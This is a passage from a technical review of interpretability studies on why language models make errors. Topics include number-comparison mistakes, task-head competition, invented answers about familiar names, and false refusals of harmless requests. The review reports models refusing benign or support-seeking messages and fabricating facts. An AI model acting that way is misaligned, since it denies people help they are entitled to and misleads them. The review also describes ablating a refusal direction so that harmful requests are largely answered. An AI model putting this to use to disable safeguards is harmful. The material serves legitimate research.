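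In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks represent information. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers. They mainly object that Makelov and colleagues' test can also reject the right direction. In the toy network, patching the third unit gives the correct output of 5, but patching only the part of that direction that affects the output gives 1.8. This objection depends on scaling, however. The output returns to 5 when that part is rescaled to length one, which Wu and colleagues report the original code does. Rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so the toy network is too simple for the test to distinguish the two directions.

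Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The feed-forward direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues also found misleading directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, but trained each one on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction would probably not work for other facts, and that researchers should test directions on examples not used in training.

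Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is about what an explanation is for. A direction that uses a dormant pathway may still help predict or control a model, but a wrong-circuit claim is about what happened during the failure. If a patch corrects the fishing-net answer through a pathway that was inactive when the model failed, the correction is not evidence of what caused the mistake. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the vector between layers, which later components cannot bypass, and confirming the direction's role with further tests.

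### The dispute over weight-sparse models

Another approach is to train models whose circuits should be easier to find. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero, then pruned them to the few components needed for a narrow task. They reported that the resulting circuits were smaller and easier to understand than those of ordinary models. A later replication mostly confirmed this, although the size advantage was weaker on one of its three tasks.

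The replication also found signs that the circuits did not reflect how the models worked. In one test, the task was to predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. This task makes no sense, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 components that did it with more than 95% accuracy. In another case, a head that normally focuses on a person's name spread its attention evenly over the text in the pruned model. The circuit worked only because its other components ignored everything except names. Some components also responded to different things before and after pruning.

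The most direct evidence came from a task in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The pruning data always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the pruned circuits did this and failed on sentences where both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on those sentences, so it could not have relied on the same rule.

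There are reasons not to dismiss weight-sparse models on this evidence. The nonsense task needed about three times as many components as the corresponding sensible one. The replication also set removed components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used average values, which may give larger but more faithful circuits. The criticism applies mainly to the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training makes a model's real computation easier to understand. One proposed improvement is to ablate many subsets of the components outside a circuit, including subsets chosen to make it fail. This would make it easier to detect a circuit that relies on one particular way of removing the rest of the network.

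### Checks for a wrong-circuit claim

These results suggest four checks for anyone who claims that a network made an error by using the wrong circuit:

1. Test the failing input itself. A circuit averaged over a dataset may combine several mechanisms or miss the one that caused a rare error. Other inputs with the same misleading cue can then show whether the result is more than a peculiarity of one prompt.
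2. Compare the suspected components with random ones of the same number and kind, using the same ablation. If the suspected components were no different from random sets, they would have a chance of only 1 in 101 of outperforming all of 100 such sets. The comparison should use inputs that played no part in choosing the components, since components chosen for their effect on one prompt will naturally beat random ones on that prompt.
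3. Correct the answer by reducing the suspected components' contribution in the full network. If the correction comes from patching a direction, the researcher also needs to show that the direction was active and affecting the output during the original failure.
4. Confirm the result with a second method. The two methods need not select the same connections. In the largest Pythia model, ACDC and a method based on integrated gradients produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.28, and at equal size their accuracy was 0.88 and 0.02. The second method needed circuits five times as large to reach 0.60, but it too found no consistent advantage for circuits tested on their own frequency band. Agreement of this kind, about what the components do, is what a wrong-circuit claim needs.

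Passing all four is good evidence that the components caused the error, but showing that they normally serve another task still requires a specificity test.

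## Experiments on competing tasks and number formats in dense models

When asked for the opposites of the same words, Llama-3.1-8B can be four times as accurate with one prompt as with another. Failures like this help distinguish the four explanations, because researchers can compare the failed prompt with one that succeeds on the same task.

### Heads that name the task

Yang and colleagues studied this variation in 13 models and 17 simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital or the company behind a product. Some prompts stated the task ("The capital city of Japan is"), while others only gave examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 attention heads.

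To find heads that name the task, the researchers projected each head's output onto the vocabulary and took the ten tokens it promoted most. A head passed on a prompt if at least one of these tokens was on a list of words describing the task, such as "city" and "capital". If it passed on at least 10% of the prompts in one style, they counted it as a "lexical task head" for that style.

The 10% threshold is unlikely to be met by chance, since ten tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 would match a list of 20 words only about 0.2% of the time. A more serious concern is that a head might just repeat a word from the prompt, such as "city" in "The capital city of Japan is". But one head in layer 16 promoted "cities" both for this style of prompt and for prompts made of examples, which contain no such word. On average, the two styles shared 73% of a task's heads, so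 copying is unlikely to explain most of them. Choosing the word lists required judgement, but lists written by three language models identified similar heads.

The researchers then tested whether these heads could determine which task the model performs. They gave the model only "Japan:", which leaves the task open, and replaced the heads' activations with scaled-up averages from prompts about capitals. This made the model more likely to name the capital, whether the averages came from instructions or examples. Averages from a related task, naming currencies, did not have the same effect, even though related tasks share many of their heads. Across the 17 tasks, the heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, so some tasks must depend mostly on other components.

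### Repairing failed prompts

Giving a model more examples usually makes it more accurate. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number or strength of active lexical task heads rose along with accuracy. Yang and colleagues also corrected some failed prompts by giving these heads scaled-up averages of their activations on successful prompts. More of the later "retrieval heads", whose output contains the answer itself (such as "Tokyo"), then produced the right answer, and they raised its logit further. The heads that name the task therefore seem to help later heads select the right fact about the subject.

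This is causal evidence for weak activation, but its strength depends on the scaling factor. At a factor of 1, each head takes the value it typically has on a successful prompt, so a correction suggests that the original value was too weak or otherwise wrong. A much larger factor might instead override a competitor. Yang and colleagues don't describe a comparison with random heads for this experiment. The model still answered some prompts incorrectly, perhaps because it hadn't learned the relevant fact.

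In another experiment, the researchers gave the model programming problems in JavaScript and amplified the heads associated with Python. At a moderate setting, the model switched to Python 90% of the time, and at a higher setting it could end up repeating the word "Python". The researchers deliberately caused a wrong-circuit error here, rather than strengthening heads that were too weak for the task. The experiment shows that components for one task can take over an input that calls for another, but it does not show how often this happens without intervention.

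### The Bluesmobile prompt

The model completed the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:" with "America" instead of "Dodge", which may be a naturally occurring case of such an error. "Dodge" is the correct answer because both examples fit the producer task, while only the North Korean one also fits the country task, since Apple is not a country.

Compared with clear prompts, such prompts made the country heads more active and the producer heads less active. The clear prompts had the same number of examples and asked about the same products, but used pairs such as "Gmail: Google". Yang and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

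The misleading prompts also contain the name of a country, so a head that responds to country names might promote words such as "nation" after "North Korea" even if it did not affect which task the model performed. A better control would mention a country without suggesting that the answer should be a country.

The researchers did not test whether removing the country heads would restore the answer "Dodge". If those heads alone caused the answer "America", removing them should produce "Dodge". If the producer heads were also too weak, the model might instead answer "The Blues Brothers", the film in which the car appears. The model sometimes gives that answer for this product, which Yang and colleagues attribute to free association taking over when the signal for the intended task is too weak.

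A similar pattern appeared in a task with lists of numbers. In the clear version, the examples were [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, so the rule was to choose the even number. The model followed this rule 94% of the time. In the ambiguous version, the second example became [4, 3] → 4, so both examples also fit the rule of choosing the first number. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the heads for "first" became more active while the heads for "even" became less active.

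The fall to 0% overstates the model's failure. Both examples in the ambiguous version fit both rules equally well, so choosing the first number is a reasonable guess, and the researchers count it as wrong only because they intended the other rule. The labels for the heads are also uncertain, since the heads identified with even numbers promoted words such as "pair", "two" and "duo", which describe any list of two numbers. The Bluesmobile prompt is a better case of an error, because one of its examples rules out the competing task.

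### Bible verses and September 11

This report's opening example comes from a 2024 study in which Meng, Huang and colleagues at Transluce presented *Monitor*, an interface for examining which neurons influence a model's answer. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked 9.11 above 9.8, the influential neurons included the Bible-verse neurons and others associated with the September 11 attacks. Verse numbers and dates both place 9.11 after 9.8. Removing the Bible-verse neurons raised the model's accuracy at comparing numbers by 21 percentage points.

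This is stronger evidence for a wrong circuit than the Bluesmobile result, because reducing the suspected neurons' contribution improved the answers. The net gain was about one more correct answer for every five comparisons. The experiment does not show what caused the remaining errors.

The evidence that these neurons normally serve another task is weaker. It comes from automatic descriptions of every neuron in the model, which Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) produced in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. The descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures, but such descriptions can miss a more general role, such as responding to any pair of numbers separated by punctuation. The claim still needs a test of whether the neurons are specific to the other task.

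Other explanations of the error don't involve verses or dates. The review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such errors to tokenisation. A model often receives 9.11 as the three tokens "9", "." and "11", so it may compare 11 with the 9 in 9.9 as though both were whole numbers. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. A model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its answer, but here it matches the error exactly. On this explanation, the comparison circuit could be working normally on the wrong values, which would be a wrong state.

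All these accounts predict the same answer for 9.8 and 9.11, but other numbers could distinguish between them. No month has the number 45, so 45.8 and 45.11 do not look like month-and-day dates. No book of the Bible has more than 150 chapters, so 200.8 and 200.11 cannot be verses either. If a model made the mistake just as often with these numbers, the more likely cause would be that it compares the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers.

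### The same error in different prompt formats

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, examined the error in the same model and concluded that it does not come from a separate circuit. The model chose 9.11 when the question followed the official chat template or had the labels "Q:" and "A:". It chose 9.8 when the question used a simpler format ending in "Answer:". Copying the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from a successful run into a failed one corrected the answer, and the reverse copy produced the error.

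Sandoval also used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features active in the two runs. Of the 20 features listed for each run at layer 10, 16 were the same, but some differed in strength. Sandoval interprets this as shared components working in a different configuration, which would be a wrong state.

The overlap doesn't rule out a wrong circuit, because two runs on the same question would probably share many features even if a few others determined the answer. Comparing formats could also miss verse neurons that respond equally to the numbers in both. Those neurons could still contribute to the error in one format while other components outweigh them in the other. Sandoval did not test the verse neurons directly.

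The paper's inconsistencies make its findings hard to rely on. In an appendix, Sandoval presents the "Q:" and "A:" format as the one that works, although it always fails in the main text's results. In the introduction, Sandoval states that the repair needs all 32 heads in layer 10, but later results show that any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads are enough. Sandoval also reports success in 1,000 out of 1,000 trials, but used a setting in which the model always chooses its most likely next token, so repeating the same prompt adds almost no evidence.

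The repair also did not generalise well. Sandoval tested five pairs of numbers and found the error in two of them, but the repair worked only for the pair 9.8 and 9.11.

| Pair | Answer in the "Q:" and "A:" format | Whether the repair worked |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Yes |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | No |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Not needed |

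These results also fit poorly with the other explanations. If the model always compared the digits after the point as whole numbers, it should have failed on all five pairs. If it treated the numbers as verses, it should have failed on 8.7 and 8.12. Both failures involved a number ending in .11, so the cause might be specific to those digits, but five pairs are too few to tell.

Published measurements suggest that the problem varies with the model and the format. Sandoval reports error rates on the 9.8 and 9.11 question of 70% for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B, 25% for Mistral-7B and 5% for Gemma-2B. These figures are rough at best, because Sandoval describes running each model ten times, and ten runs cannot produce a rate of 25% or 5%.

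*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested models on a harder task, comparing numbers written in different notations. The best model with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 70%, while GPT-4.1 scored over 92% and made errors most often when the two numbers were close. Two older models almost always chose the second number because they were imitating the example in the prompt. All of these models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to how often current models make such mistakes.

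### Arithmetic in three formats

A model may also solve a calculation in computer code but fail when the same calculation appears in ordinary symbols. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* whether models use different circuits for the two formats. They gave three Llama models the same problems written as symbols, Python code and short word problems. The largest, Llama-3-8B, answered 96.9% of the multiplication problems correctly in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in words.

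The researchers looked for important neurons in the second half of the network, at the last token before the answer. For each format, they used attribution patching to choose candidates and activation patching to rank them. They kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. In Llama-3-8B, they analysed 784 such neurons for addition.

Two tests confirmed that the shared neurons mattered. In the first, setting them to their average values severely damaged performance, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect. In the second, keeping the shared neurons and setting all the others in those later layers to their averages preserved most of the performance if the shared set was large enough. The attention heads and earlier layers kept working normally throughout, so the second test does not show that the shared neurons can do arithmetic alone.

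The main experiment used problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one and left the rest of the network unchanged. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. In division, it corrected about 90% when the successful run was a word problem, but the results varied more when it was code. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

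Naganna and colleagues conclude that most of these failures come from a shared circuit in the wrong state. The shared neurons make it unlikely that each format has an entirely separate arithmetic circuit. But the researchers identified these neurons using only problems the model had solved. This method would miss a competing circuit that became active only during failures, so the results can't rule out a wrong circuit in the sense used here.

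### Whether the transferred activations carried the answer

The high recovery rate would be less informative if the copied activations already contained the answer. Suppose the model correctly calculates 17 + 26 = 43 in code but answers 53 in symbols. Late in the successful run, one neuron might represent results from 40 to 49 and another results ending in 3. Copying both activations into the failed run would make it output 43, whether or not its own arithmetic had recovered.

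Several details suggest this happened. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the vector that passes between layers. In Llama-3-8B, these classifiers passed 50% accuracy at layer 19 in every format and reached 92–97% at layer 29. The transfer covered layers 16 to 31, so 13 of its 16 layers were at or after the point where the classifiers could usually read the answer.

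The neurons' apparent roles suggest the same conclusion. Naganna and colleagues labelled each neuron by whether it responded to the numbers being combined or to their result. In Llama-3-8B, about 79% of the labels for addition written in symbols concerned the result, such as its range or digit pattern. The random neurons do not resolve the question, because they would be unlikely to carry the answer.

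A more useful control is to copy the same neurons' activations from a different problem. If activations from 31 + 25 made the model answer 56 instead of 53, the transfer would be carrying a specific answer. If they made it answer 43, the transfer would have restored the circuit's ability to solve the original problem. The researchers included transfers between different problems in their design, but they discuss only the results for matching problems and random neurons. They could also have copied activations averaged over many problems with different answers, much as Yang and colleagues did to avoid transferring a particular answer.

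The experiment still shows that the rest of the network can use the right activations when it receives them, so the error probably did not arise in the last steps before the output. The reason the activations were wrong is less clear. The late neurons could have ended up in a wrong state because an earlier component passed on the wrong numbers or because a circuit for another task interfered.

### Competition in factual recall

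In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for competition between answers to factual questions. Given the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called", the model produced "Malaysian" instead of "Ringgit". Both words gained support in the earlier layers, but an attention head in layer 15 then extracted "Malaysian". The researchers suggest that two circuits may have been competing.

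They did not test this by removing the head on the failed prompt, and "Malaysian" could be the start of "Malaysian ringgit". Even if "Malaysian" is an error, the head may have been part of the right circuit but selected the wrong information, which would be a wrong state.

Their other results provide some causal evidence of interference. In GPT-2 medium, they ran circuits for different kinds of fact without the rest of the network and measured how often the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens. For questions about a country's language, this rose from 16% in the full model to 75% with the circuit alone, so something outside the circuit must have been suppressing the right answers. For questions about the colour of the inside of a fruit, however, it fell from 93% to 13%, which means the circuit was missing something important. Neither result shows that another task was the source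 of interference.

A later replication study, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), examined prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. In Llama 3.1 8B, the learned answer competed with the answer in the prompt. The researchers had difficulty isolating the attention heads responsible when they ablated the most influential ones. Competition may therefore be easy to observe in the output even when no small set of components controls it.

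### Which explanation each study supports

Removing the Bible-verse neurons gives the strongest evidence for a wrong circuit, while amplifying lexical task heads gives the clearest evidence for weak activation.

| Study | Intervention on failures | Explanation best supported | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, failed prompts | Amplified the heads that name the task | Weak activation | Amplification may have overridden a competitor |
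| Yang and colleagues, Bluesmobile | None on the competing heads | Wrong circuit, tentatively | The country heads may not have caused the answer |
| Transluce's *Monitor* | Removed the Bible-verse neurons | Wrong circuit | The neurons may have a more general role |
| Sandoval | Copied attention outputs between formats | Wrong state, tentatively | The repair worked for one pair of numbers, and the reported methods conflict |
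| Naganna and colleagues | Copied activations between formats | Wrong state in late neurons | The activations may have carried the answer |
| Yao and colleagues, Malaysia | None on this prompt | Wrong circuit or wrong state, tentatively | The answer may not have been an error |

None of these studies shows that a circuit was missing. A missing circuit is unlikely to explain the arithmetic failures, because the model solved the same calculations in another format using many of the same neurons. It could still explain the failures that Yang and colleagues could not repair. Determining whether the model lacked a fact or could not access it would require testing it with other prompts for the same fact.

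## False recognition of names and false refusal of harmless requests

A language model that lacks a fact should say so. Whether it does depends on a separate decision about whether to answer at all, and a familiar-looking input can make that decision wrong. For example, a model can make up an answer because it recognizes a well-known name, or refuse a harmless request because it contains a word associated with harm.

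### A familiar name with unknown details

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku invents answers. When they gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the usual conversation format, it had no information about anyone of that name and guessed "Pickleball". When a user asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him, because its later training as an assistant had taught it not to guess.

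In the attribution graph for the apology, features related to sport promoted the names of sports, while a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology. Features that respond to almost any conversation with a user activate the "can't answer" group, so declining seems to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names add to this activation. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model outputs "Basketball".

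The researchers then activated the known-answer features in the original model on the Batkin question, which made it name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited these features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical".

The same mechanism helps explain an error that occurred without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, an author of the study, it said it could not confidently name one. The researchers' account of the Karpathy error has three steps:

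1. Karpathy's name activates several of the features for known people and known answers, though more weakly than Jordan's name does.
2. These features suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features.
3. The model no longer declines, so it makes a plausible guess, a famous paper from Karpathy's field.

Inhibiting the known-person and known-answer features strongly enough made the model decline the Karpathy question. Activating the known-answer features on the Batson question made it invent a paper.

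A shortcut explains these results better than a wrong circuit does. Karpathy's name is familiar to the model, and the model can usually answer questions about familiar names. The features also help on ordinary questions, as the Jordan test showed.

The fault could also be a badly set threshold. As an invented example, suppose the "can't answer" signal starts at 5, recognition of a name subtracts from it, and the model declines if more than 2 remains. Batson's name subtracts 0 and Jordan's subtracts 5, so the model declines the question about Batson and answers the one about Jordan. Karpathy's name subtracts 3, which leaves 2, so the model answers. Lowering the threshold to 1 would make the model decline the Karpathy question without changing the other two results. Inhibiting recognition would also make it decline, so we cannot tell from the researchers' intervention whether the recognition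 signal or the threshold was at fault.

The account also appears incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations to have an interesting effect. A few selected graphs also cannot show how many invented answers arise this way.

### Features for known and unknown names in Gemma

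Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's open Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out names that fell in between.

They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. They scored each candidate for "known" as

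separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

and reversed the subtraction for "unknown". To find a general feature, they took each candidate's lowest score across the four kinds of name and chose the candidate for which this was highest.

The chosen features could distinguish some famous names from close look-alikes, so resemblance does not always cause false recognition. In the 2-billion-parameter model, "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated the "known" feature, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated the "unknown" one.

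Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether the features affect refusals by asking 100 questions about unknown names of each kind. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline to answer almost all of them. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

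The "unknown" feature also affected recall. Some later attention heads, which retrieve facts about a name, attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names. A false signal that a name is unknown could therefore both trigger a refusal and weaken the circuit that retrieves the answer.

### Whether models normally use these features

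In these steering experiments, the researchers added a vector about twice as long as the model's own activation vector. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the features still matter at values they take on ordinary questions. They copied a feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known one and calculated

share reproduced = (refusals after copying − refusals before) / (refusals for unknown names − refusals for known names)

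If a model declined 10% of questions about known names and 60% about unknown ones, and copying raised the 10% to 15%, the feature would reproduce a tenth of the difference. (These figures are invented.)

Che and Li confirmed that strong steering with the "unknown" feature works, but setting either published feature to natural values reproduced only a small fraction of the difference. A separate refusal direction did have an effect at natural values, so the test could detect one. The published features may therefore track whether a name is known without being the main cause of the model's refusals.

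One of Ferrando and colleagues' experiments is harder to dismiss on these grounds because it removed a signal instead of exaggerating one. They edited the model's weights so that no component could write to the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. But the edit removed the direction at every token, not just at the name, so part of the effect may have come from elsewhere in the prompt.

Replications in other models have had mixed results. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a recognition feature in Qwen3.6-27B, but steering with it did not improve the model's decisions about when to decline. Ablating 200 features had a much larger effect than ablating random ones. Incorrect answers about known names rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to 0%. The comparison with random features showed that these features affected the model's answers, but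 not that they controlled refusal.

An undated forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, repeated the Batkin test in the base version of Gemma, which has no training as an assistant. The model did not refuse by default, and its most likely answer was "golf". Boosting 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top answer. Those features probably include some for basketball itself, so the boost may have supplied the answer rather than a general sense that the name was familiar. Ablating all of them on the Jordan prompt did no more damage than ablating the same number of random features.

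### Models that answer by default

Unlike Claude, which refuses by default, Qwen3-1.7B seems to answer by default and to refuse when a question contains a late date. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked the model 784 factual questions. It answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and declined 147. All the refusals were on questions about events after the expected end of the model's training data, and nearly all questions about such events named a year. The model declined none of 153 obscure questions about earlier events, and answered about two thirds of them incorrectly.

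A recognition switch set the wrong way is only one possible explanation for the invented answers to those obscure questions. The refusal circuit may have received too little input, or the model may have had no component that detects when it lacks knowledge of older facts. Kazei could make every response open like a refusal by pushing the model's activations in one direction, but only about a third were actual refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words had the same effect. The direction therefore seems to control how a response begins more than whether the model detects that it lacks the answer.

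A model may also distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names internally without acting on the difference. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names. Simple measures of how concentrated a layer's activations were could separate famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. Yet the models declined to answer only twice across 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which were about obscure or invented athletes. Recognising a name also did not guarantee knowing about the person. Under strict grading, the smallest model answered reliably about none of 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for 19.

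False recognition still occurs in recent models. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14–20% of synthetic names. The test was behavioural, so it does not show what causes the mistake.

Fame does not explain every invented answer. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models had to choose between two scientists. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of all the questions, but in only 45% to 57% of the questions where the models hallucinated, depending on the model and setting. If fame drove the errors, the share should have been higher among the hallucinated answers.

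### Words that trigger false refusals

Assistants also learn to decline harmful requests. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular dangers that feed into more general "harmful request" features, which promote a refusal. They suggest that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm in its initial training, and that later training connects them to refusal. If so, a harmless request that activates a feature for one of those dangers could also push the model toward refusing.

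Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, used gradients to estimate how strongly each word in a prompt influenced such refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a request for a recipe for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor", the most influential words included "dangerous" and "explode". The model agreed to help when the researchers changed these to "bold" and "burst". It also refused to explain how to "bomb the test at school" but accepted the same question with "fail" instead of "bomb".

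The word swaps are better evidence than the gradients, because they changed the model's answer. But the published pairs are a few chosen examples, and for this analysis the researchers added an instruction that encouraged refusals. The swaps also don't show which components caused the refusal. A separate measure suggested that the influence of the sensitive words was concentrated in the first 15 of the model's 32 layers.

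Wu and colleagues used an automatic search to write 582 prompts likely to cause false refusals. Llama refused 65% of them and 13% of the prompts in XSTest, an earlier set written by hand. Claude 3.5 refused 74% of the new prompts and 19% of XSTest, and GPT-4o refused 27% and 8%. The search optimised its prompts against Llama, and all three models date from 2024, so these figures do not show how often people encounter false refusals today.

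### How training creates the triggers

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked in the training examples for the source of false refusals. A harmful request usually contains harmless parts, such as "Can you help me" or "create a video". If the model learns to refuse the whole request, it may also associate those parts with refusal.

To extract these "refusal triggers", the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely". They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o answered it. They then produced three paraphrases of each trigger, each less similar to the trigger than the last.

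The researchers tested the triggers on a version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little. It refused 4% of them before safety training and 71% after training with a weight of 0.2 on harmful examples and 0.8 on harmless ones. The rate was also 71% for the closest paraphrases, then fell to 64% and 45% as the paraphrases became less similar to the triggers. When the researchers trained only on harmful examples, the model refused 96% of even the least similar paraphrases. It had learned to refuse almost everything, so this result is weak evidence about how similarity affects refusal.

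Xue and colleagues also compared hidden states, the model's internal vectors, in a version of Llama 2. They measured the cosine similarity between each prompt's last-token vector and the vectors of the triggers, and averaged it from layer 15 onwards. Harmless questions that the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than questions it answered were.

This is a correlation, and refusal could be causing the similarity. In the later layers, the vector at the last token may already represent a coming refusal. The trained model refused about 95% of the triggers, so any other question it was about to refuse might resemble them for that reason alone. Measuring similarity in the model before safety training would avoid this problem.

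The researchers' remedy is stronger evidence that the triggers matter. They replaced about 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples with 248 harmless examples derived from the triggers and paired with helpful answers. The table shows the percentage results for the modified Llama 3 model.

| Test | Before safety training | Trained with general examples | Trained with trigger examples |
|---|---|---|---|
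| General questions refused | 5 | 57 | 21 |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0 | 96 | 1 |
| Database questions refused | 1 | 99 | 5 |
| Harmless requests that mirror harmful ones refused | 10 | 96 | 56 |
| Hard test of false refusals, refused | 17 | 100 | 59 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 86 | 1 | 8 |

Every refusal rate in this experiment stayed above its original level, although Xue and colleagues write that the remedy reduced refusals to below that level. The remedy was least effective for the harmless requests most similar to harmful ones. When the researchers based the harmless examples on less similar paraphrases, refusals of general questions rose from 21% to 55% and 60%. The benefit therefore depended on teaching the model to answer requests that closely resembled the harmful ones.

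Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a safety dataset alone raised its refusals on XSTest from 11% to 47%, while adding harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, paired with helpful answers, reduced them to 6%. Both studies show that training can create and largely remove the association, but neither identifies the model components responsible for it.

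### A shared direction for refusal

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) directly tested such a mechanism using messages in which people disclose suicidal thoughts. These messages share language with dangerous requests but call for support. Of the eight models tested, Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21–28% of the messages and Llama-3.1-8B with 9–19%. Most of the others, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, rarely refused.

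The researchers calculated a refusal direction from ordinary requests, leaving out any related to suicide or self-harm:

d = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

They then removed this direction from the model's activations h at every layer:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

where u is d rescaled to length one. In Phi-4-mini, this reduced refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 12%, while removing a random direction left them at 94%. The direction therefore has a clear role in refusing harmful requests.

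The direction also contributed to refusals of people seeking support. On Reddit posts selected to include many that the models had refused, removing the direction reduced Phi-4-mini's explicit refusals from 19.7% to 0.5%, while removing a random direction reduced them to 17.2%. Llama's overall refusal rate, which also counts evasive replies, fell from 34.0% to 0.3% when the direction was removed and to 30.9% when a random one was.

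Together, these tests provide better evidence for a wrong circuit than the Karpathy case does, because the same direction served another purpose and removing it stopped the false refusals. But the definition also requires the intervention to correct the output, and the new responses were often still poor. In Phi-4-mini, the share of responses with at least one safety problem, such as giving inaccurate information or failing to acknowledge the person's distress, rose from 45% to 71%.

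When Goel and colleagues gave Phi-4-mini labels describing each post and instructions written with clinicians, it refused only 1.7% of the same posts, and 2.9% of its responses had a safety problem. A missing circuit is therefore unlikely to explain the model's worse responses without this help. When the researchers restored the part of the refusal signal that the instructions had reduced, refusals rose to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of responses had a safety problem. The instructions must also have improved the responses through other components, perhaps by strengthening ones that were too weak without them.

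### A wrong circuit or a wrong threshold

Removing the refusal direction does not show why the model activated it. The model may have mistaken a harmless message for a harmful one, or it may have correctly given the message a lower harm score but used too low a cutoff for refusal. Removing the direction would stop the refusal in either case.

The scores could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose harmful requests score between 8 and 10, and the model refuses anything above 4. If the harmless requests it refuses score 5 or 6, raising the cutoff to 7 would correct every false refusal without allowing any harmful request. If those harmless requests also score between 8 and 10, no cutoff would work, and the fault would lie in the components that produce the score. Goel and colleagues found that the refusal direction could separate refused disclosures from those the models answered. To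 test for a threshold error, they would also need to compare the refused disclosures with harmful requests that the models refused.

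## What routing records of mixture-of-experts models show

Software can log which experts a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model runs for each token at each layer. For the question about the load on a fishing net, a log might show that the router in layer 20 sent "net" to experts 5, 17 and 90, among others. To call that choice wrong, a researcher would have to know what those experts do and whether others would have done better. Researchers can test whether others would have done better by trying other routes, but what the chosen experts do is still in dispute.

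### One word in two senses

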